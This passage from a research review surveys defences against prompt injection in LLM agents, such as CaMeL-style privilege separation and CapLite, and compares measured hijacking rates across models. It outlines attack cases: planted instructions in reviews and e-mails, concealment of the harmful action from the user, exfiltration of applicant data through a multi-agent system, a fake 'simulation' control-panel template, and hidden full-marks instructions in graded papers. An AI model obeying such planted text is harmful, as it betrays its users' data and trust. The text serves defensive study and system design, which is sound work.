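In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents in which the quarantined model can pass only four kinds of data to the privileged one: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. They argue that none of these can carry an instruction worded by the attacker. As in Willison's design, the privileged model sees only a variable name in place of any free text.

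- **Shopping:** A seller's rival plants an instruction in a product review. The quarantined agent reduces each review to two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent receives these numbers for every review, along with the number of reviews, and takes the median of each score. One hijacked reading can't move a median far, as long as most reviews are honest.
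- **Scheduling:** The quarantined agent reads the other party's e-mails and returns a list of time slots. The privileged agent has the user's calendar but never reads the e-mails. The topic of the meeting goes into the calendar entry through a variable.
- **Bug fixing:** The quarantined agent reads the bug report and a read-only copy of the code. It returns the position of the faulty file in a numbered list, together with the line numbers. The privileged agent has to work out the fix from these.

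| Agent | Tasks completed without the defense | Tasks completed with it | Attack success rate without it | Attack success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, and the tests mainly confirm that the code implements it correctly. The loss of usefulness in bug fixing is more informative. A scheduler needs only a few time slots from an e-mail, so the restriction did not make it less useful. A bug report explains what the software should have done, and that explanation is lost when only a file number and some line numbers are passed on.

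This approach also differs from CaMeL in that a developer designs the interface between the two agents once for each application, and the user never has to approve anything. CaMeL is meant for a general assistant whose tasks nobody knows in advance.

Harmless data can be hard to separate from instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting the outside documentation a coding agent needs into a strict format, with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubts that this is strict enough, since an attacker could invent a method name that reads like an order to delete files.

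### A model for each call

LACUNA, the system that let a local model read a contract while a hosted model wrote the program, treats a request to a model as an ordinary function call, and each call can go to a different model. Zhao and colleagues suggest a large model for planning, a small, fast one for routine subtasks and a trusted local one for sensitive data. The dual-LLM pattern is a special case of this design, with two models and a fixed division between them.

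Assigning the calls sensibly doesn't protect anything by itself. Zhao and colleagues call such a division "only a routing convention" and warn that "a misrouted call still leaks". For example, the program's author may intend only the local model to read the contract, but if one line pastes part of the text into a prompt for the hosted model, the provider receives that part.

LACUNA uses a compiler to separate reading from acting. Confidential text sits in a wrapper that only certain code may open, and the compiler checks each piece of model-written code before it runs. The code can use only the tools and data available at that point in the program. If one line breaks a rule, none of the code runs, so a forbidden step can't leave a task half done. The check is designed for the case where the model might be hostile, and it applies the same limits to strong and weak models.

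On AgentDojo, 7 of 949 attacks succeeded against LACUNA with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high. The compiler can't stop a hijacked model from misusing a permission the task needs. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the protection as only as tight as the permissions the developer grants to each call.

### CapLite and rules written by small models

In CaMeL, people write the security policies and the model writes only the program. Other defenses have the model write the rules as well. *Progent* (2025) restricts an agent to the tool calls its task requires, using a policy in a special-purpose language. IPIGuard fixes a graph of tool calls before the agent reads any outside data. DRIFT uses a planned sequence of calls and a checklist of their parameters. In each case ordinary code enforces what the model wrote, so mistakes in the model's rules weaken the protection.

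In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested whether small models can write such rules. They ran the defenses on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Thirteen had 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and the other two had 32 and 35 billion. Within each defense, one model filled every role. Each defense faced 929 attacks per model, or 13,935 in total. The table includes CapLite, the alternative they built.

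| Defense | What the model writes | Models with a successful attack | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15 of 15 | 2,322 | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A policy | 14 of 15 | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of calls | 13 of 15 | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A sequence and a checklist | 11 of 15 | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
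| CaMeL | A program | 3 of 15 | 20 | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan, which code checks | 0 of 15 | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |

When the model writes down what is allowed, its mistakes let attacks through. Progent's policies were also often too strict. Without an attack, undefended agents completed 59.4 percent of tasks, while those with Progent completed 43.8 percent. DRIFT's results overstate how well it worked, because the four models on which no attack succeeded completed fewer than 10 percent of their tasks and so did little that an attacker could exploit. With Llama-3.1-8B, 71 attacks succeeded against the agent using IPIGuard, compared with 33 against the undefended agent.

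CaMeL's failures were mostly broken programs, which stop the task but do no harm. On eight of the 15 models, more than 15 percent of runs ended without a program that the interpreter could execute, and on Granite-4.2-8B, 68 percent did. CaMeL lets the model try to repair a program up to ten times, which explains much of its cost.

In CapLite, code rather than a model decides what is allowed. The code first sorts the tools into those that read and those that write, using verbs such as "get" and "send" in their names and descriptions. It blocks any tool that it can't sort. In each write tool, it then marks the arguments that determine whom or what the action affects, such as recipients, amounts and file identifiers.

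Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to tell ana@example.com when tomorrow's meeting starts. One call to the model, the Planner, receives only this request and the tool descriptions. It commits to a single write action, a message to that address. A second call, the Reader, looks up the meeting with read-only tools, and a third, the Composer, writes the message. If the plan had left a blank, such as which event to move, another call would have filled it by choosing from values that code had extracted. Before the action runs, ordinary code called the Mediator checks that the Planner committed to it and that every marked argument exactly matches something in the user's request.

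A planted instruction therefore can't add a write action or redirect one to a recipient that the user didn't mention. The request about Bob's document contains no address, so CapLite has to ask the user to confirm one.

No attack succeeded in the 13,935 runs. Xu and colleagues also tried 7,432 attacks that named the tools the attacker wanted and 272 that they had designed against CapLite itself, and all of these failed. Both parts of the rule were necessary. On eight of the models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when the researchers removed the Mediator, and 53 succeeded when they let the Planner add write actions after reading.

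On average, CapLite completed about as many tasks as CaMeL (29.0 percent against 27.2) with less than a fifth of the tokens, but results varied widely between models. With Granite-4.2-8B, which rarely wrote a working CaMeL program, CapLite completed 28.6 percent of tasks and CaMeL 7.3. With the more capable Gemma-4-12B, CaMeL completed 55.5 percent and CapLite 42.0, because CaMeL's programs, unlike CapLite's plans, can loop over records and branch on what they find.

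Both are far below the undefended agents' 50.2 percent. In the runs without attacks, about 43 percent of CapLite's failures came from plans with wrong or missing write actions. Another 8 to 12 percent came from requests for confirmation, which counted as failures because nobody was there to answer. A real user would often have answered, so CapLite may be somewhat more useful in practice than in these tests. All these figures come from one benchmark.

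### Which model should fill which role

A weak model can reasonably fill the quarantined role. Debenedetti and colleagues note that extracting data is likely to be easier than planning and writing code, so a smaller model could do it. It would be cheaper and faster, and it could run on the user's own machine, so the planner's provider would never receive the mail. A weak model may be easier to hijack, but in this role it has no sending rights, like the reader in the invented example.

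The planner needs more skill, because it has to write a working program for data it can't look at. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a test of LACUNA with simulated customers, the compiler rejected 3.2 percent of the code that a weak planner, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote for retail tasks and 89 percent of what it wrote for telecom tasks. The rejected code did no harm, but most of the telecom conversations made no progress.

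A stronger planner doesn't necessarily write better security rules. Xu and colleagues found no such trend in the range they tested. Under Progent, the attack success rate rose from 3.0 percent with the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2 percent with the largest. Part of the reason is that the larger model was easier to hijack even without Progent's policies. The policies reduced successful attacks from 63 to 28 with the smallest model and from 278 to 132 with the largest, a little over half in both cases. Hosted models may do better. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that its defense cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 30.7 to 1.3 percent. Until someone compares small and large models over a wider range, a builder is safer using rules that come from people or fixed code and keeping the stronger model for planning.

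There is also little direct evidence for pairing a strong planner with a weak reader. Both Xu and colleagues and Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model in both roles. The case for the mixed pair rests on the design's structure, which protects only against hijacking. A weak reader will also make more mistakes even when it hasn't been hijacked, such as picking the wrong Bob from the notes, and a planner that never reads the notes can't catch them.

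### False data and tasks that the designs can't do

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection (2026)*, a formal analysis of these designs, states that the dual-LLM pattern guarantees only that an injection can't add a tool call. The injection can still make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. If a stranger's message falsely says that tomorrow's meeting has moved to Friday, the assistant may follow its plan and change the calendar. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a program that trades stocks according to social media posts. An attacker who floods the site with negative posts can influence the program's trades without including any instructions. Restricting the data types doesn't help, because a false number still passes the type check.

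False data can also determine which action an agent takes when its plan contains alternatives. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, calls this attack branch steering. For instance, a fake button can lead the agent into a branch that is part of its plan but dangerous in the circumstances. Branches can also leak secrets. If a program sends a message only when the notes contain a certain word, anyone who sees the message learns something about the notes, even if the message doesn't quote them. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind.

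The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent queried a database of job applicants, a second sent notifications, and a third coordinated the two, with CaMeL protecting each agent. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address. The coordinator included the database text in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and e-mailed the applicants' details to the attacker. To prevent this, the researchers passed instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the separate channels.

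Some requests don't fit these designs. An assistant can add the tasks from Julia's latest e-mail to a to-do list, because the list entries are only data, but it can't "do whatever Julia asks", because the contents of her e-mail would then determine its actions. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the lost usefulness came from fixing the plan before reading a result that showed another step was needed. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the larger commercial models in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* kept at most 57 percent of their normal performance under the design, while some small open models improved by up to 19 percent.

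The designs also protect much less against misconduct than against hijacking. Willison's pattern gives the privileged model full use of the tools and relies on it to serve the user. CaMeL's policies and CapLite's Mediator place some limits on a planner with aims of its own. Such a planner couldn't, for example, have CapLite send mail to someone the user never mentioned. But neither design checks whether a message is true. If the user asks for a refund from an airline and gives the airline's address, a message that invents a death in the family would pass CapLite's check because the user named the recipient.

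## Human attackers and recorded attacks

Separating reading from acting limits what a hijacked reader can do, but it doesn't change how often attackers hijack the reader. A builder who wants to use a cheap model as the reader still needs to know whether injections succeed against it more often than against an expensive one.

### The belief that larger models are easier to hijack

Some early experiments suggested that larger models are easier to hijack. This seemed plausible, since a model that follows its user's instructions better should also follow an attacker's better.

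Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, tested this with translation. They asked models from six families to translate 817 factual questions between English and four other languages. In the hostile version, each question began with an instruction to answer it instead of translating it. They counted an output as a translation if it ended with a question mark. When GPT-3 and InstructGPT translated from English into German and French, accuracy on the hostile questions peaked at the second or third of four model sizes and then dropped sharply. Injections also worked better in English, the language the models knew best. Between German and English, accuracy averaged 63 percent when the hostile text was in German and 49 percent in English.

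The trend was fragile even in these results. Adding one example translation to the prompt removed it for Llama 2, and it reversed in two later OpenAI models, although they were as large as the biggest InstructGPT model. Sun and Miceli-Barone tried only one injection, and all of their models are now several generations old, so the finding is mostly of historical interest.

Another 2024 paper, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* by Howe, Zajac and colleagues, isolated the effect of size better by using Pythia, a family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters that all had the same training data and procedure. The models did simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether an e-mail was spam, while an algorithm searched for ten tokens (short pieces of text) that would make them answer wrongly when added to the end of the input. Larger models were somewhat harder to fool,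 but the effect was weak and noisy. Using a version of the same model from a slightly different point late in its training could change robustness as much as a tenfold increase in size.

Size made a clearer difference once the researchers trained the models on successful attacks. The larger models learned to resist from fewer examples and ended up more robust. Training on random-token attacks also helped models with more than 100 million parameters resist the much stronger optimized attack. That attack's success rate fell below 25 percent after four rounds of training for these models, but was still close to 70 percent after ten rounds for the best of the smaller models. However, a small model with this training was more robust than a large one without it.

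The added tokens were mostly gibberish, so Howe and colleagues did not test whether better instruction-following makes a model easier to hijack. Their results suggest that a model's resistance depends heavily on what its developer trained it to resist, and later tests on much larger models support this.

### A public competition against 13 models

The attackers in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) were people competing for $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, a security company, held the competition with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models.

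In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task for its user, and the participant could write part of one outside source, such as an e-mail, a code comment or a web page. Participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent e-mails, and the participant had to write a fake marketing message that made the assistant mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The competition had 41 such scenarios, and the results cover the 37 that came after a pilot round.

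Most scenarios required an attack to pass two tests. First, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. Then a language model scored the agent's final reply on criteria that always included concealment, which meant hiding all signs of the injection and the harmful action from the user. Dziemian and colleagues added the second test because users tend to read only the final reply. A user who learns at once that the assistant has marked a message as read, for example, can still open it.

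Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 is the strongest of the three Claude models in the competition. The rate was 1.0 percent against the middle one, Sonnet 4.5, and 1.3 percent against the smallest, Haiku 4.5. Within this family the weaker models were easier to hijack, contrary to the older belief. The same was true of Amazon's two models, where the more capable Nova 2 Lite was harder to hijack than the older Nova 1 Premier.

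Differences between developers were much larger. Attackers succeeded more than six times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model in the competition. A flagship model is therefore not always safer to expose to strangers' text than a budget model.

Dziemian and colleagues also compared the attack success rate against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to resist attacks better, but differences in capability account for only about a tenth of the variation (0.31² ≈ 0.10). If the two were unrelated, 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong about 30 percent of the time (*p* = 0.3). With so few models, the correlation would have to be about 0.55 to meet the usual 5 percent standard, so the study could easily have missed a moderate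 link. The researchers think that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85 percent on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 percent against Kimi K2.

### What the success rates measure

The percentages are low partly because the researchers counted every try as an attempt, including those that participants didn't submit for judging. Participants could look at the agent's response and revise an attack before submitting it. Overall, 3.2 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8 percent of the 67,634 that participants submitted.

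The participants also knew more than most real attackers would, and the organizers asked developers to turn off any additional filters. But participants had only one chance to influence each conversation, while a real attacker might send a second e-mail after seeing how the assistant answered the first. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating the hijacking rate, *h*, of a particular mail assistant.

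Even for comparing models, the overall rates depend on the concealment test. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and passed the concealment test in about 53 percent of those cases, which gives its overall rate of 8.5 percent. The share that passed was 24 percent for Opus 4.5 and 42 percent for Haiku 4.5. Dividing the overall rates by these shares suggests that Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2 percent of attempts and Haiku 4.5 in roughly 3 percent. These figures are approximate because nine of the scenarios used only one of the tests. Much of the gap between Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 therefore comes from what they told the user afterward. For a quarantined reader whose output goes to another program, with no user reading it, the smaller gap in harmful actions is the relevant one.

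Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so some models were attacked more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 received 12,000, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88 percent of all activity. The organizers reduced this problem by hiding the models' names. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate. Successes also accumulated at a fairly steady pace, so extra attempts alone don't explain a higher rate. But the number of attackers doesn't measure their skill, and a few very good ones could have concentrated on certain models.

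The models also differed in whether they used thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The organizers turned it off for most models but left it on for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5. This affects the comparison within the Claude family, because Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, had thinking on and the two larger ones had it off. If thinking helps a model notice injections, Haiku 4.5 would have done worse without it, and the effect of size is larger than the difference in measured rates. Dziemian and colleagues tested the effect of thinking only on Kimi K2. When they reran recorded attacks on it, 30 percent succeeded with thinking and 35 percent without.

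### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

An attacker usually doesn't know which model reads the mail, so it matters whether an attack written for one model works on another. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all 13 models in the competition and two that had not been in it. In their transfer matrix, each row contains the attacks that originally succeeded against one model, each column is a model they were tried on, and each cell gives the share that succeeded.

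Attacks transferred more easily from robust models to vulnerable ones than in the other direction. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1 percent worked on Sonnet 4.5, but 25 to 64 percent worked on other vulnerable models. The researchers infer that an attack must exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks work on the vulnerable models but not on the robust ones.

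Part of this pattern may be due to the scenarios rather than the attacks themselves. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios, but they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The 44 attacks therefore come from a minority of scenarios, and if those were easy to attack on any model, the attacks would transfer well regardless of how they were written.

Either way, the matrix suggests that a builder can't count on two different models to catch each other's failures. If the mail assistant uses Opus 4.5 as its reader and a more vulnerable model as its checker, an injection that works on the reader has perhaps an even chance of working on the checker too, as long as the checker also reads the injected text. Using models from different developers didn't prevent this. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation and gave it a fake control panel, worked with very small changes in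 21 scenarios and on nine models.

The overall transfer rates ranged from 2.5 percent on Opus 4.5 to 53 percent on Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked at least once. They also somewhat understate how vulnerable the robust models are, since most of the attacks came from successes against vulnerable models, including 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

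### The same attacks against newer models

Once people have found good attacks, testers can replay them on each new model. This takes little effort and tests every model on the same attacks in the same scenarios. Gray Swan built such a benchmark from another 28 scenarios, keeping 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. All of the models had thinking on, which removes one of the problems with the competition.

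| Model | Successful attack within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Sol is the most capable of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and Luna is one of the company's small models. An attacker was more than twice as likely to succeed against Luna as against Sol, and about three times as likely to succeed against Sonnet 5 as against the stronger Opus 5. For a builder who has already chosen a developer, this is fairly direct evidence that the developer's cheaper model is easier to hijack.

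The order doesn't follow capability at the top, though. Mythos 5 is clearly better than Opus 5 at exploiting software flaws, but it was slightly easier to hijack. New generations don't always improve either. The hijacking rate fell by almost two-thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 but hardly changed from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Models from different developers also differ more than models within the same family, and Sonnet 5 was much harder to hijack than Sol.

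Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards, while the other models ran on their public services, which may have had some. So although Anthropic is reporting on its own models, the comparison doesn't clearly favor them.

By September 2026 the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0 percent of the time against that model, 4.8 percent against Opus 5 and 6.5 percent against the earlier Fable 5. The best model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2 percent, and most of the rest were between 24 and 53 percent. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, so a less expensive model can resist these attacks better than most of its larger rivals.

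Opus 5 had scored 2.0 percent in July. The set of attacks had changed since then, so the increase to 4.8 percent doesn't mean that the model became less secure. The testing conditions had changed too, because in September a classifier passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8, as happens in Anthropic's products. For Fable 5.1 it passed on 23 percent of requests. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which is too few to tell the two models apart. The two sets of runs also weren't comparable, since the classifier mostly switched models on coding tasks.

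Newer models continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Small models are improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) recommends the model for summaries and browser use, both of which expose a model to strangers' text. Haiku 5.5 costs about 75 percent less to run than Haiku 4.5 and scores more than twice as high on a benchmark of office work (1,620 points against 735). A measurement of how easily attackers hijack small models can therefore go out of date within a year.

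### Repeated attempts

A single attempt succeeded 3.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5. These rates happen to be close to the 3 and 0.2 percent in the invented example of a weak and a strong reader, although Sol, which corresponds to the weak reader, is its developer's strongest GPT-5.6 model.

That example assumed that attempts are independent. If they were, the chance of at least one success against Sol in 15 attempts would be

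1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 0.38

The measured figure is 20.0 percent, a little more than half of that. Seven independent attempts would have given the attacker about the same chance as these 15 did. The table shows the same calculation for every model whose single-attempt rate appears in the two system cards.

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | 15 attempts if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
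| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The measured rate is lower every time, and rounding could explain the difference only for Fable 5.1. The rate is lower because successes cluster. A model may be quite vulnerable in some scenarios and almost immune in others, so an attacker who has failed 14 times is probably facing a hard scenario and has a below-average chance on the fifteenth attempt. Using similar attacks also lowers the rate, because a model that ignores one version of a trick tends to ignore the next.

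Suppose, as an illustration, that Sol is completely immune in 77.6 percent of scenarios and that each attempt succeeds 13.8 percent of the time in the other 22.4 percent. One attempt then succeeds 3.1 percent of the time on average, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 20 percent. Both figures match the measurements. If each attempt instead had an independent 3.1 percent chance of success in every scenario, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In the illustration, that chance cannot exceed 22.4 percent, however many attempts the attacker makes.

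Real models probably lie somewhere in between, since few scenarios are likely to be perfectly safe. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an older Gray Swan benchmark that allowed up to 100 attempts. Against Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38 percent for ten and 99 percent for 100. Repeated attempts therefore helped attackers less than independence would imply, but still made success much more likely.

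Clustering partly helps the builder, who can find and remove vulnerable tasks. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 mostly in scenarios where the model operated a computer through the screen. Their success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1 percent in those scenarios, 0.3 percent in coding and zero in tasks that used ordinary tools. A mail assistant that reads messages through a mail tool instead of a browser would avoid most of that risk without changing models.

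However, clustering doesn't reduce the average number of hijacks. If attackers send 10,000 different hostile messages to assistants that run on Sol, a 3.1 percent hijack rate produces about 310 hijacks, whether the hijacks are spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of task. The expected-loss formula should therefore use the rate for one attempt. The rate for 15 attempts is more useful when the attacker needs only one success, as with one valuable mailbox.

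An attacker who finds a working message will stop experimenting and send it to everyone. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A rate of 0.2 percent applies while an attacker is still searching, and it can badly underestimate the damage once the attacker has found a message that works.

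### Hidden instructions in graded papers

In the competition, attackers had to make an agent take an action. A quarantined reader can't take actions, but an injection can still change what it reports. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in about 40,000 grading trials. Models graded 72 student papers and 72 professional research papers on a scale from 0 to 10. Some copies contained a hidden instruction to award full marks, either one sentence or a long paragraph, placed at the beginning, middle or end.

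Injections led GPT-4o mini, the weakest model in the study, to raise its scores by nearly 20 percentage points on average. The average increase across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro was 2.6 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro accounted for most of the risk among these three. Long injections at the beginning or middle of the research papers raised its scores by more than 10 percentage points, while those at the end had no effect. Injections at the end worked best on GPT-4o mini.

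An inflated grade, like any false number, would pass the type check in the design by Jacob and colleagues. When the reader's job is to produce a judgment, such as a grade, a reader that is more resistant to attack provides protection that the system's structure can't.

The study can't separate the effects of model size and age, because GPT-4o mini is both smaller and much older than the other models. It also used simple injections that were not adapted to each model, so the strong models' results show little more than that they resist crude attempts.

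Builders also can't count on the reader to report an attack. The three stronger models usually didn't follow the injected instructions, but they mentioned an injection in only 1.4 percent of trials, and GPT-4o mini never mentioned one. A lack of warnings in the mail assistant's log is therefore weak evidence that no one has tried to attack it.

### What recorded attacks can show about a weaker model

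A high success rate on recorded attacks is strong evidence that a model is easy to hijack. The attacks used against Luna already existed, and an attacker would need no special skill to reuse them. Given these results, a builder should not let Luna both read mail from strangers and send messages.

A low rate is much weaker evidence, because nobody wrote the recorded attacks for the model under test. Models that competition participants tailored attacks to tend to do worse on the benchmark than models they never targeted, so Anthropic dropped older models from its September comparison. Small models may benefit from this difference more than large ones. If participants mostly attack flagship models, a budget model faces only attacks written for other models, and its score will look better than it would if 464 people had spent three weeks attacking it.

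Recorded attacks also become less useful as developers learn from them. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, to help make future models more robust. That should make the models safer, but a later model may do well partly because it has learned to recognize familiar tricks. How robust a model appears therefore depends a good deal on how new the attacks are. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) notes that the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests, but in Anthropic's figures from the same month, attackers succeeded against Sol within 15 attempts a fifth of the time.

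None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size the way Howe and colleagues did with Pythia. Sol and Luna may differ in how much training against injections they received as well as in size. A builder choosing between finished products doesn't need to know which factor explains the results, but anyone predicting how the next small model will behave does. If training is the main cause, a developer could make a small model that resists injections well, and the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash suggest that this is possible.

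The ranking may not hold against an attacker who studies one model. In Anthropic's July tests with an attacker optimized for coding tasks, Sonnet 5 resisted slightly better than Opus 5, although Sonnet 5 had been almost three times as easy to hijack with recorded attacks.

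## Adaptive attackers and long tasks

A test with recorded attacks measures a model's average performance over a fixed set of messages. An attacker who can adjust to the target needs only one message that works, so a model can do well on the test and still do badly against the best message the attacker can find.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A ignores 990 of 1,000 recorded attacks, and that each of the other ten hijacks it 60 percent of the time. Each of the 1,000 attacks hijacks model B 5 percent of the time. The average attack success rate is 0.6 percent for A and 5 percent for B, so A looks about eight times safer. But an attacker who tries these messages at random will hijack A after about 170 attempts on average, and can then reuse the message that worked, which succeeds twelve times as often as any attack on B.

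### Three tests on Claude models

For this reason Anthropic does not rely on recorded attacks alone. The system card for Claude Opus 5 reports three further tests on four Claude models, each without additional safeguards. The conditions favor the attacker, who can prepare for each scenario in advance and attempt it many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and every extra attempt risks detection.

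| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | Shade, after practice on these scenarios against earlier models |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | Shade, practicing directly on the test cases |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | Professional testers |

Shade is an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. In the computer-use test, the model operates a graphical interface. For the browser test, Anthropic chose environments where the model always sees the planted text, and a program checked whether the injection had worked. Browsers need a separate test because, as Anthropic points out, any page, embedded document or advertisement can carry an instruction, and an agent in a browser can take many actions an attacker might want, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

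The next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with thinking on. The number of scenarios with at least one success is in parentheses.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
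| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |

On the recorded attacks, Sonnet 5 was the easiest of these four models to hijack, and Mythos 5 was nearly as hard to hijack as Opus 5. In the browser test, Sonnet 5 was the hardest to hijack, and attacks succeeded 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. A builder who chose a model for reading web pages using the recorded attacks would have ranked Mythos 5 well ahead of Sonnet 5.

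The percentages make the difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in the browser look larger than it is. Attackers got through in a similar number of scenarios against each (9 and 11). In those scenarios, they succeeded in about four of ten attempts against Opus 5 and in little more than one of ten against Sonnet 5. An attacker who has found a weakness in Opus 5 can therefore exploit it more reliably.

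Sonnet 5 did worse than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in computer use, but the comparison covers only 14 scenarios. If two models were equally easy to hijack, a gap as wide as one hijacked scenario against four would still appear about a third of the time. The coding results for these three models are also too close to rank them.

A persistent attacker has a fair chance of succeeding even when each attempt rarely works. In coding, only 0.56 percent of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but with 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, the attacker broke 13, or about a third. Independent attempts at that success rate would have broken about two-thirds, so here too the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios.

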